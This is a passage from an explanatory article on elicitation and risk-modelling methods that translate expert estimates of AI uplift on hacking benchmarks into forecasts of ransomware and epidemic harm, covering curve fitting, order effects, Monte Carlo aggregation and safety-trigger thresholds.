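The organisers invited twenty experts, of whom eleven accepted and nine took part. They split the experts into two groups, A and B, and put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. Each task took 15 minutes. The participants had seven and a half minutes to read a summary of the task and write down an estimate, five to discuss it with their group, and two and a half to revise it.

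Two participants left after the first hour and the organisers discarded the answers of two others, so the estimates for the three hardest tasks come from five people, three in group A and two in group B. The table shows the average final estimates, calculated from the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published.

| Hardest task the AI model can solve | First Solve Time | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
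|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time raised the group's chance of success from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, those models had reliably solved most tasks with a First Solve Time of up to 32 minutes, but few with longer times. A straight line between the first two averages in the last column gives 33 per cent at 32 minutes.

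The range given for an AI model that saturates Cybench, solving practically every task, is 40 to 65 per cent, but the participants never considered such a model. The organisers had left out the four slowest tasks, three of about five hours and one of about 24, because these had less to do with malware. Strictly, the range applies to an AI model that can solve Frog WAF and usually fails at anything harder.

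The range also doesn't show how the answers were distributed. For Frog WAF, the five final estimates were 38, 38, 70, 70 and 75 per cent. Their average is 58, which isn't close to any of them. The median is 70, but it would have been 54 if one more member of group A had left early.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Its members took success on the hardest tasks as a sign of broad ability. One described Just Another Pickle Jail as "very impressive to me even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on". Another expected the abilities behind Frog WAF to "generalize to other reasoning tasks".

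Group B thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of the ability to develop real malware, which involves many interconnected problems. This group also raised the doubts about criminals' ability to build effective tools around an AI model. One member estimated 33 per cent, admitting that they could not solve Just Another Pickle Jail in four hours but adding that "building LLM tools is still hard".

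The main question is how far an ability shown on a self-contained puzzle carries over to a long, untidy job. A person who can solve Frog WAF has probably spent years learning other useful hacking skills. That inference is less safe for an AI model, which may have been trained intensively on similar puzzles. Murray and colleagues report that experts in the later ransomware study made a related point about ransom negotiations. The experts thought that earlier AI models that were good at coding were usually good at negotiating too, but that newer training methods had weakened the link.

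However, the hardest tasks are less isolated than group B's argument suggests. As a member of group A pointed out, the attacker cannot see Frog WAF's source code, and the task combines several environments that use different programming languages. Group B's doubt about criminals' skills also depends on the tools available to them, and it would be much weaker if somebody sold a ready-made tool.

Murray and colleagues use the term "inference gap" for the distance between what an evaluation measures and what experts must infer from it. They argue that more hacking-competition tasks would not narrow this gap. They recommend evaluations closer to real attacks, and combinations of evaluations with different weaknesses.

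Some of the agreement within each group came from the discussions. For Just Another Pickle Jail, the members of group A started at 40, 55 and 60 per cent and ended at 55, 60 and 60. In group B, one participant wrote that the discussion gave them reason to think less about whether Frog WAF was hard and more about whether it was "representative of a real network environment". Because the five participants had talked in two separate groups, their final estimates were not five independent opinions.

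Murray and colleagues suggest that group B's estimates could serve as a conservative lower bound. But the estimates for the hardest tasks are the opinions of two people, and the true uplift could be even smaller, for example if the AI model's mistakes exposed the attackers.

With the other nodes unchanged, group A's average for Frog WAF would raise the annual harm to 2.9 times the baseline, and group B's would raise it to 1.5 times.

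AI models have not settled the question either. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reran the pilot with panels of five simulated experts. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. A Claude Opus 4.1 panel generally gave higher estimates than group A. However, SaferAI's own simulated experts tended to agree with the more conservative humans, according to the cyber report by Murray and colleagues. Which human group a simulated panel matches more closely may depend mainly on the AI model and the prompt.

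The members of such a panel also add little independent judgement. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five different expert profiles with five identical forecasters, the averages changed by only 2 to 3 points.

### Joining the anchors

To turn five sets of answers into a curve, Murray and colleagues used Bayesian interpolation. This method starts with a family of possible curves and a prior, which states how plausible each curve is before anyone looks at the answers. The answers then change these probabilities:

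P(curve | answers) ∝ P(answers | curve) × P(curve)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A curve becomes probable if it was plausible to begin with and passes close to the experts' estimates.

There are too many possible curves to check them all, so Murray and colleagues sampled them using Markov chain Monte Carlo. In its basic form, a computer starts with one curve, changes it slightly and compares the two. If the new curve is more probable, the computer moves to it. If the new curve is only a third as probable, the computer moves to it one time in three. After many rounds, the share of rounds spent in each region of curves is close to that region's probability. The average height of the visited curves at 180 minutes is the estimate for a 180-minute task, and the spread of their heights at that point shows the uncertainty.

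Murray and colleagues chose a Bayesian method because it helps avoid overfitting, or treating the noise in a few data points as a real pattern. It also gives less weight to tasks on which the experts disagree. They do not say what family of curves they used. They offer the result to illustrate the general trend, without claiming precision at any one point.

A simple way to give less weight to tasks with more disagreement is to weight each answer by one divided by the variance of the answers for that task. An answer for It Has Begun would then count more than a hundred times as much as one for Frog WAF. This would fix the curve most tightly at the easy end, where everyone stayed close to the 25 per cent they had been given and the AI model makes little difference. It would also treat the disagreement over Frog WAF as random error around a true value near 58, when the participants held two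 distinct views. Fitting a separate curve for each expert would preserve both views.

Piecewise linear interpolation is a simpler method that joins neighbouring anchors with straight lines. It is easy to check and requires no assumption about the curve's overall shape, but it reproduces every irregularity in the answers. For example, Group A's average falls from 41.5 per cent for Network Tools to 39 per cent for Unbreakable. Under the later definition of the hardest solvable task, the value should never fall.

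Monotone regression enforces this rule by replacing averages that decrease from one task to the next with their combined average. Group A's seven answers for Network Tools and Unbreakable average 40.4 per cent, so the curve would stay at 40.4 per cent between those two tasks and then rise.

Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve. If p is the probability of success and t the First Solve Time, a simple version is

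ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(t)

where a and b are numbers chosen to fit the answers. The left-hand side is the log-odds, a way of writing a probability that has no upper or lower limit. A straight line in log-odds can therefore never give a probability below 0 or above 100 per cent. It can still fall below the baseline, however, unless the organisers build in a floor.

### Between the anchors and beyond them

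The choice of method matters far more outside the range of the anchors than inside it. Expert 4, a member of group A, gave final estimates of 45 per cent for Unbreakable (123 minutes) and 60 per cent for Just Another Pickle Jail (244 minutes). The simplest way to estimate the value for a 180-minute task is a straight line. The task is 57 minutes beyond the first anchor, and the anchors are 121 minutes apart, so the result is

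45 + 15 × 57/121 = 52 per cent

A line can also use the logarithm of time, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from two to four. The table compares four curves through the same two estimates and includes the expert's answers for two other tasks.

| Curve through the two estimates | 7 min | 180 min | 330 min | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in time | 31% | 52% | 71% | 208% |
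| Straight line in log time | −18% | 53% | 67% | 99% |
| Log-odds in log time | 6% | 53% | 66% | 88% |
| Log-odds in log time, with a floor at 25% | 26% | 53% | 67% | 92% |
| Expert 4's own answer | 28% | Not asked | 75% | Not asked |

At 180 minutes, all four curves agree to within about a point. For a 24-hour task, close to the slowest in Cybench, they range from 88 per cent to an impossible 208 per cent. The 24-hour estimate remains uncertain even without the impossible value. If attackers could achieve at most 80 per cent, because some victims would detect any malware, a similar curve would still give 53 per cent at 180 minutes but only 78 per cent at 24 hours. The two estimates are not enough to determine whether such a ceiling exists.

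A curve that is accurate at one end of the range may not be at the other. The straight line in time gives the most absurd figure for the 24-hour task, but it comes within 3 points of the expert's answer for the 7-minute task. At 330 minutes, not far beyond the second anchor, all four curves are 4 to 9 points below the expert's answer.

Adding the 330-minute answer does not help much in extrapolating to the 24-hour task. A straight line in log time through the last two estimates, 60 and 75 per cent, reaches 148 per cent at 24 hours. Adding the answer raises the 24-hour value of the log-odds curve without a floor from 88 to 99 per cent. The result also depends on how difficulty is measured. In the list of 42 tasks that Murray and colleagues later ranked by First Solve Time, Unbreakable is 31st, Just Another Pickle Jail is 36th and the slowest task is 42nd. A straight line by rank through expert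 4's estimates for Unbreakable and Just Another Pickle Jail gives 78 per cent for the slowest task.

When a value is interpolated, the estimates on either side limit the error. If the expert's probability never falls as tasks get harder, the value at 180 minutes must be between 45 and 60 per cent, so the midpoint, 52.5, is at most 7.5 points from what the expert would have said. Beyond Frog WAF, the same assumption narrows the value only to between 75 and 100 per cent. These limits apply only to the error from drawing the curve. If the expert is wrong about both anchors, the values between them will be wrong too.

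In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues apply the estimates as a step function rather than a curve. They use the value for the hardest anchor that the AI model can be expected to solve. For expert 4, an AI model that could solve tasks of up to 180 minutes would get 45 per cent. This method cannot produce an impossible value, but it understates the risk between anchors whenever the estimates rise. It also gives every AI model beyond the top anchor the same value. For Cybench, the anchor that stands for saturation is only 38th of the 42 tasks.

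People and AI models also seem to find extrapolation hard when they aren't fitting a curve. Lorenz and Fritz had AI panels predict one AI system's score on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, from the scores of 22 others. The largest errors came when the missing system had outperformed all the others. When the panels repeated an earlier expert study of melting ice sheets, two AI models' median estimates of the sea-level contribution in 2300 under strong warming differed by a factor of 2.6. The human experts' estimates also varied more for later dates and stronger warming.

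Asking an expert about the hardest task is therefore better than calculating a value for it by extending the curve. The expert's answer may be little more than a guess, but it will come with a reason and a range, and other people can challenge it. The calculated value depends mostly on an assumption about the curve's shape that no cybersecurity expert made.

### Order effects

All participants in the pilot saw the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some told Murray and colleagues afterwards that they had felt drawn to raise their estimate each time. Estimates should rise with difficulty, or at least not fall, but this urge may have made the curve too steep. Because everyone saw the same order, the pilot's data cannot show how much of the rise was due to the tasks' difficulty and how much to their order.

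The experts did not always give rising estimates. None of the three remaining members of group A gave a higher estimate for Unbreakable than for Network Tools, and two gave a lower one. In the later study, the experts received all the task descriptions together, which Murray and colleagues suspect may also have encouraged rising estimates. Their simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates for harder tasks, which may mean that the pressure to be consistent affected them less, or only that they were less consistent.

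Presenting the tasks in random order would help. Suppose that experts add 2 points with each new task, whatever it is. If five tasks always appear from easiest to hardest, the last gets 8 extra points and the first gets none. If five experts each see a different order, arranged so that every task appears once in every position, each task gets 4 extra points on average. The curve is then 4 points too high throughout, but its slope is correct. A group that discusses one task at a time needs a common order, so this works best for private estimates made before the discussion. The organisers can then show each expert their answers arranged by difficulty and ask about any estimate that is lower than the one for an easier task.

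Another remedy is to use a separate panel for each anchor, so that nobody sees more than one task. This removes order effects, but differences between panels can then look like differences between tasks. If the pilot had asked only group A about Network Tools and only group B about Frog WAF, the estimate would have fallen from 42 to 38 per cent even though the second task is much harder. Every panel could also answer one common question to correct for this. Five panels of five would still require 25 experts, and SaferAI sent twenty invitations but only seven people finished.

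### Tedious tasks and sudden jumps

The dip at Unbreakable is probably due more to the task than to the participants. Its First Solve Time is almost three times that of Network Tools, but one participant called it "more tedious" and less creative, and another worried that the time was misleading. Solving it mainly requires getting around a long list of forbidden characters and words with tricks that others have already described. A task may also take a long time because it depends on one obscure fact, in which case solving it is weak evidence of an AI model's general ability.

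On a curve, a task with an inflated solve time looks like a point where extra ability brings no extra risk. A straight line in log time between group A's averages for Network Tools and Just Another Pickle Jail gives 52 per cent at Unbreakable's 123 minutes, 13 points above the group's actual estimate. Lorenz and Fritz's AI panels estimated 51 and 61 per cent for Unbreakable, their largest departure from the human groups. The panels may have relied more on the stated solve time, while the humans judged the task itself. Lorenz and Fritz also suggest the inflated time may explain the gap.

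Using two or three tasks with similar solve times at each anchor would make the curve depend less on any one task. The organisers could also ask a few hackers beforehand which tasks are slow but not difficult, and swap each of those for a neighbour in the difficulty ranking. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues pick tasks at regular intervals along the ranking, then make similar swaps to cover more kinds of skill.

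The curve should still show real jumps. Murray and colleagues report that in the ransomware study, the experts' estimates for gaining entry stayed flat over the easier tasks, jumped, and then became flat again. The experts generally agreed that being able to do the easier tasks would hardly help an attacker, while the later tasks involved exploiting the kind of flaws that let an attacker in. The estimates for locking the victim's files were flat at first and then rose sharply. If an attacker lacks only one ability, an AI model's progress in other abilities may make little difference until it acquires that one.

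A smooth curve spreads such a jump over the whole gap between two anchors. Suppose the chance of success is 25 per cent for an AI model that can solve tasks of up to 150 minutes, and 60 per cent for any better model. A straight line between anchors at 123 and 244 minutes gives 41 per cent at 180 minutes, which is 19 points too low, and 30 per cent at 140 minutes, which is 5 points too high. Fitting a more elaborate curve to the same two estimates would not show where the jump is.

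More anchors would show more of the curve's shape, but each one takes up the experts' time. In the ransomware study, one more anchor per node would have raised each expert's 50 estimates to 60. It therefore makes sense to add anchors only where neighbouring estimates are far apart. In the pilot, the largest gap in the overall averages was the 13 points between Unbreakable and Just Another Pickle Jail, and the later ranking has four tasks between them. Expert 4's estimates rise from 45 to 60 per cent. An estimate of 47 for a 180-minute task would place most of that rise after that point, and an estimate of 58 would place most of it before. Before choosing the anchors, organisers can also ask the experts which ability an attacker at this step most lacks, then place one anchor just below the point where an AI model would acquire it and another just above.

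## From single estimates to a full risk model

A score-to-harm mapping for a single node, like the one from SaferAI's pilot, does not give the total harm. In their December 2025 cyber study, Murray and colleagues built a mapping for every node they expected AI to change substantially, then combined the mappings into an estimate of annual harm.

### Nine scenarios, one with human experts

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method. They kept nine for the cyber study, favouring common, realistic attacks that AI seemed likely to help. The nine range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, so the team could look for signs that AI lets attackers take on larger victims.

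Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. The nine experts each gave 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The team also asked for written reasons. Lorenz and Fritz later analysed these and found that the experts had left 13 per cent blank.

Murray and colleagues skipped the four attack steps with a baseline of 85 per cent or more. At such a step, even a perfect AI model could increase the number of successful attacks by at most 18 per cent. At a step with a baseline of 50 per cent, it could double them.

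But that limit applies to each step separately, and attackers get through all four steps only about 59 per cent of the time. If AI made all four certain to succeed, there would be 1.7 times as many successful attacks, and the risk model would not show the increase.

Every uplift estimate starts from a baseline, so a wrong baseline can mislead the whole panel. Murray and colleagues had a cybersecurity expert review each baseline. They tested one reviewer by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities and inventing reasons for the new values, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three values, and a false figure is easier to notice than a merely uncertain one.

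### Turning each answer into a distribution

An expert's best guess is usually the value they consider most likely, or the mode. Multiplying modes does not give the most likely total or the average total. Murray and colleagues therefore fit a probability distribution to the best guess and range in each answer, then multiply values drawn from these distributions.

They model probabilities with the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that can skew in either direction. Suppose an expert's best guess for a step is 90 per cent, and they are 80 per cent sure that the true value is between 69 and 95 per cent. A beta distribution with parameters 10 and 2 fits this answer closely, but its mean is only 83 per cent, because the true value has more room to fall below the best guess than above it. For an attack with four such steps, multiplying the best guesses gives a 66 per cent chance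 of success, while multiplying the means gives 48 per cent.

Quantities such as the number of groups have no natural upper limit. For these, the team uses the PERT distribution, a version of the beta distribution that runs from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*, with a mode *m* and a mean of

(a + 4m + b) / 6

The baseline for the number of groups has a low value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a high value of 40. If 1 and 40 were absolute limits, the mean would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6, or 13.5. The actual fit allows a small chance of values outside that range, which raises the mean above 13.5.

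The difference between most likely values and means matters once the nodes are multiplied together. With the most likely values, the ransomware baseline came to about $102 million a year. Replacing the number of groups, the attempts, the ransom and the recovery cost with their means, calculated in the same simple way, gives about $182 million from the same expert estimates.

A narrower range can also look like a fall in risk. If an expert kept the best guess of 10 groups but gave limits of 5 and 15, the mean would drop from 13.5 to 10. AI-simulated experts supplied the numbers for the other eight scenarios. They often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which partly explains some of the apparent falls in risk.

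### Sampling and multiplying

Murray and colleagues arrange the nodes in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. The root node is the AI model's benchmark level, expressed as the hardest task it can solve. The ransomware network has two roots, one for Cybench and one for BountyBench. Setting a root to one of the five anchors determines which of an expert's five distributions each node uses. A user who is unsure of an AI model's level, or who thinks criminals use several AI models, can instead give each level a probability.

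The computer then picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every node from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to estimate annual harm. It repeats this many times, and the results form the distribution of total harm. This is a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random draws to approximate a calculation that would be hard to do exactly.

The ransomware attack needs every step to succeed, but the method also allows for alternative routes. If attackers have a 30 per cent chance of getting in by deceiving an employee and an independent 40 per cent chance of getting in through a software flaw, and can try both, their chance of getting in is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 58 per cent.

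A toy example shows how modest changes add up. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and AI raises each chance to 60 per cent. AI also increases the number of groups by 20 per cent, the attempts per group by 30 per cent, and the damage by 10 per cent.

| Node | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 100 | 130 | 1.3 |
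| Chance that all four steps succeed | 6.3% | 13.0% | 2.07 |
| Damage per successful attack | $1m | $1.1m | 1.1 |
| Annual harm | $62.5m | $222m | 3.6 |

No single input rises by more than 30 per cent, yet the harm rises about 3.6-fold. Murray and colleagues work out each node's share of such a rise by comparing the logarithms of the multipliers, which add up to the logarithm of the total multiplier. In the toy case, the better chance of success accounts for 57 per cent of the rise, the extra attempts for 21 per cent, the extra groups for 14 per cent and the extra damage for 8 per cent.

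Drawing all the values from one expert at a time keeps each expert's view of AI intact. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave four nodes unchanged and another thinks it will double all four. Annual harm then either stays the same or is multiplied by 16, for an average multiplier of 8.5. Picking an expert separately for each node would lower the average to 5.1, and seven in eight draws would combine the two experts' values into a view that neither holds.

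Within one expert's draws, however, the nodes vary independently once the benchmark levels are set. If an expert is unsure whether criminals can use AI well, their errors should go in the same direction on every node, but independent draws let some of these errors cancel. The network also has no link between the chance of success and the number of groups, though more criminals would presumably attack if attacks worked more often. Experts can allow for this when they estimate the number of groups, but the calculation doesn't require it.

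Experts must also estimate the same quantity that the formula uses. The ransomware worksheet gave a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and a mean payment of $550,000, and experts then had to estimate the average ransom. The human experts took this to mean the average among victims who pay, as the team intended. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise with two panels of five AI-simulated experts, four of the five in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. A risk model that multiplied this by 30 per cent again would put the expected ransom at about $50,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6 per cent of $550,000.

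### Where the nine experts disagreed

The experts' estimates of quantities varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. As the benchmark tasks became harder, the spread grew for quantities but stayed about the same for probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. If a step already succeeds 60 per cent of the time, an expert can multiply that figure by at most 1.67, whereas the number of groups could rise tenfold.

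The ceiling is probably only part of the explanation, because the quantities also depend on what criminals choose to do. In the discussion, some experts argued that the main obstacle to entering the ransomware business isn't technical. LockBit, once a leading supplier of ransomware, required a deposit of one bitcoin from crews that wanted to join. Others expected newcomers to manage without a supplier by using old, publicly available ransomware code, and some doubted that victims would pay a gang with no reputation. The main argument for uplift in the number of attempts was that AI could automate the slowest technical work. The argument against was that a group might not want to attack more often, since that could draw police attention.

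According to Lorenz and Fritz, the experts' median estimates at the hardest anchor were 30 groups (baseline 10) and 400 attempts per group per year (baseline 200). Together, these increases would mean six times as many attempted attacks, even if no step of an attack became more likely to succeed. The mean estimates in the first round were higher, at 52 groups and 524 attempts. A few large answers can raise the mean well above the median. For example, eight answers of 30 and one of 230 have a median of 30 and a mean of about 52.

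Written reasons do not always help settle such differences. Lorenz and Fritz's two AI panels gave medians of 27 and 175 groups at the same anchor, although both named the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and the limited capacity of ransomware suppliers. They differed on how many more groups could attack before those obstacles stopped the growth.

Murray and colleagues also examined whether experts were less sure when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the stated range and the distance of the best guess from the group's mean. A correlation of 1 would mean the expert's ranges were always wider when their best guesses were further from the mean, and 0 would mean the two were unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

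A low correlation may indicate overconfidence, but doesn't prove it. An expert with better information than the others can reasonably be confident in an unusual estimate, and the whole group may be wrong. The correlation still matters because the calculation uses the stated ranges without adjusting them. An expert near 0.08 may have given very narrow ranges for some estimates far from everyone else's, and these count as much as the estimates of a more careful expert.

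One expert gave the same answer for a node at all five anchors, although harder tasks are supposed to represent more capable AI models. This could be a lapse of attention or a considered view, for instance that the node depends on something AI cannot change. Several experts argued this way about the size of the ransom, which they said depends on what the company can afford.

The experts' estimates rose more steeply on BountyBench than on Cybench, perhaps partly because BountyBench is the indicator for the nodes for number of groups and number of attempts, both of which can grow without limit.

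The distribution of total harm also developed a heavier tail as the AI model approached saturation, meaning that very high values made up more of it. Murray and colleagues consider this natural, since nobody has yet observed such an AI model being used in crime. At least three quarters of the draws were below the mean. With nine experts drawn equally often, each supplies 11 per cent of the results. If one expert's totals are far above all the others', the 95th percentile of the panel's distribution depends only on that expert's estimates.

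### From a tolerated level of harm to a trigger score

One can also read the mapping backwards, starting with the level of harm that society will tolerate and finding the score at which an AI model would exceed it. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at SaferAI, propose in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that developers set their safety thresholds this way. They want the tolerated level expressed as a probability of a certain amount of damage per year, and think regulators should ideally set it.

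A risk model links the tolerated harm, the AI model's score and the strength of the safeguards, so that any two determine the third. Suppose society tolerates $100 million of additional harm a year, and an AI model with a certain score would cause an additional $400 million if all attackers could use it freely. The safeguards then have to keep an attacker's chance of getting access to 25 per cent or less. If a model with a higher score would cause an additional $1 billion, the limit is 10 per cent. If a developer cannot get the chance of access below 25 per cent, the trigger is the score at which the additional harm would reach $400 million. Campos and colleagues would have the developer halt development at that score until its safeguards improve.

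They give a fictional example of such a rule. If an AI model reaches 60 per cent on Cybench, the developer must protect it from theft at level 3 of a published security scale, to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. They concede in a footnote that such links between scores and harm are still difficult to establish. Such rules also need to be ready early, because scores can rise quickly. According to Murray and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20 per cent of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached roughly 55 to 60 per cent by the autumn. Campos and colleagues recommend predicting which triggers the next AI model will reach and preparing the safeguards before training it.

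Developers' own rules have been much less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 16 per cent on turning its risk tolerance into measurable criteria. The developer had described benchmarks it could use as indicators, but had not set thresholds for them or clearly based them on risk modelling.

Even with a complete risk model, uncertainty about harm makes the trigger uncertain. The invented figures below show expected harm in millions of dollars a year. Their spread grows with the AI model's level, as it did in the ransomware study.

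| Benchmark level | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 140 | 270 |
| 2 | 160 | 200 | 510 |
| 3 | 220 | 330 | 970 |
| 4 | 320 | 590 | 1,950 |
| 5 | 520 | 1,210 | 4,410 |

If the tolerated harm is $500 million, the trigger is level 5 using the median, level 4 using the mean and level 2 using the 95th percentile. If it is $250 million, the 95th percentile exceeds the limit even at level 1, so every AI model on the scale would need the safeguards. A developer should therefore commit to one of these measures before it sees any test results, because afterwards it could pick whichever one allowed the release. With a small panel, the 95th percentile may depend on a single expert, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

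The pilot's two groups show how large the effect can be with real answers. Campos and colleagues suggest asking which task an AI model would have to solve to raise a criminal group's chance of deploying malware by 10 percentage points, which in the pilot meant from 25 to 35 per cent. Linear interpolation between the average estimates puts group A at 35 per cent for a First Solve Time of about 25 minutes, and group B at 35 per cent for more than four and a half hours. The AI models of early 2025 reliably solved most tasks of up to 32 minutes, so they would have met a trigger based on group A's estimates but fallen far short of one based on group B's.

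The shape of the curve contributes to this, because a small change in the estimated harm moves the trigger a long way where estimates rise slowly. Group B's average rose by only 5 points over the 86 minutes of solve time between the anchors on either side of the trigger, so raising the tolerated probability by 2 points would move the trigger by about 34 minutes. The same increase would move it by about 5 minutes on group A's steeper curve.

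The ransomware distribution cannot by itself show whether a limit on the chance of a disaster, such as the 1 per cent in the fictional example, has been met. It describes the experts' uncertainty about average annual harm and leaves out random variation from year to year. It can support a claim such as "we are 90 per cent confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion", an example from Murray and colleagues' methodology paper, but it does not give the probability that damage in a particular year will pass $500 million. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $0.5 million each and the other costs $100 million, the average is about $1.5 million per attack, and a reader given only that average could not tell that a $100 million attack was possible. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates harm from rare, severe events, and recommend modelling extreme events separately.

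They also advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at present. They describe the results as illustrations, not forecasts, and ask for further validation, partly because most of the estimates came from simulated experts. But they think comparisons can already be useful, for example in deciding which attacks to defend against first.

Comparing harm with and without AI is safer than relying on absolute estimates because some errors cancel. If the baseline assumes 10 ransomware groups but there are really 20, and AI triples the number either way, harm is twice the estimate both with and without AI, so the ratio is unchanged. This error would make a trigger stated in dollars wrong by a factor of two, but would not affect one stated as a multiple of the baseline. A trigger stated as a multiple would still be affected by errors in the uplift estimate, and it would permit more additional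 harm in scenarios where crime is already costly.

Publishing numbers also makes errors in them easier to find. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and yearly crime figures show no increase, somebody should re-examine the model's estimates. The comparison would have to account for the prediction's assumptions, including that every attacker has full access to the AI model and that defences have not improved since 2025.

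## Asking directly about the final harm

Organisers can also name an evaluation result and ask experts directly for the probability of a catastrophe given that result. Each expert then does privately the reasoning that a risk model would lay out in nodes. For one ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues instead needed 50 estimates from each expert, which they combined using a formula that the experts had not chosen. A single answer takes much less time to give, so organisers can ask about many different evaluation results.

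### The 2025 study of epidemic risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent.

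The participants then gave the same probability under thirteen hypothetical conditions, each supposing a certain AI capability. For the conditions that named an evaluation result, they were to suppose that AI had achieved it in the first quarter of 2026. One of these used the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on this test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5 per cent. Some other capabilities produced increases of similar size, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports similar results for the forecasters. The two groups do not always agree. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than experts did, as Williams reported in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

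The figure of 0.3 per cent is not a baseline in the sense used for the ransomware case, because it does not assume that attackers have no help from AI. It is an unconditional forecast, which already allows for the chance that AI will do well on the test. If E is the epidemic and C is the evaluation result, an expert's answers should satisfy

P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

An expert who puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent overall and 1.5 per cent given the evaluation result C cannot consistently put the chance of C above 20 per cent, since C would then contribute more than 0.3 per cent to the overall risk. If the expert thinks C is 10 per cent likely, the risk if C does not occur must be about 0.17 per cent. An epidemic is then nine times as likely with C as without it, although the two published figures differ only by a factor of five.

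The factor of five also describes the group's medians, and may not describe any one expert. For example, if one expert's estimate rose from 0.01 to 1.5 per cent, a second's stayed at 0.3 per cent, and a third's rose from 1 to 2 per cent, the median would rise fivefold, from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, as in the study. But the first expert's estimate would have risen 150-fold, and the third's would only have doubled.

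Two of the study's conditional estimates are also hard to reconcile. The median expert gave 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test, but only 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, which is much closer to an actual attack. The answers don't necessarily conflict, since an AI model that matches leading virologists might also help people who are already skilled, and the gap may be noise. But the experts may have moved to roughly the same figure for any condition that sounded alarming.

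Direct questions can also cover safeguards. The institute asked the experts to suppose that two measures were added to the scenario in which half of non-experts can make influenza. Developers would keep their leading AI models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Major economies would require companies that make DNA and similar molecules to order to screen their customers and orders. With both measures in place, the median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, which removes about nine tenths of the increase. The 0.4 per cent does not apply to the condition in which AI only matches the virologists on the test, because the experts were not judging the measures under that condition.

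### When the supposed result has already happened

The experts answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Most expected AI to reach the capabilities in the questions between 2030 and 2040. The participants did not know that Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study who works at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, was already testing AI systems on the troubleshooting test. In April 2025 the results showed that OpenAI's o3 could match a group of top-performing virologists. It scored 44 per cent on the test, while expert virologists with internet access had averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks that AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

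TIME reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", which presents the conditional estimate as the current one. An expert who believes that P(E | C) is 1.5 per cent, and who then learns only that C is true, should indeed believe that the risk is 1.5 per cent. In practice, the expert always learns something else too. Here the experts would also have learned that an AI model had passed the test at least five years earlier than most of them expected, which could change their estimate of the risk.

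Suppose an expert is unsure whether the test measures the kind of help an attacker would need. Given that AI passes, the expert puts the risk at 2.7 per cent if the test is a good measure and 0.3 per cent if it is a poor one, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is 1.5 per cent. The expert then learns that AI passed in early 2025, and judges that such an early pass was three times as likely if the test is a poor measure. The chance that it is a good one falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the risk becomes

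0.25 × 2.7% + 0.75 × 0.3% = 0.9%

This expert has not broken any rule of probability by settling on 0.9 instead of 1.5 per cent. An early pass can also raise the estimate, because it suggests that AI is progressing faster than the expert believed, so the models of 2028 may be more capable than the expert assumed when answering.

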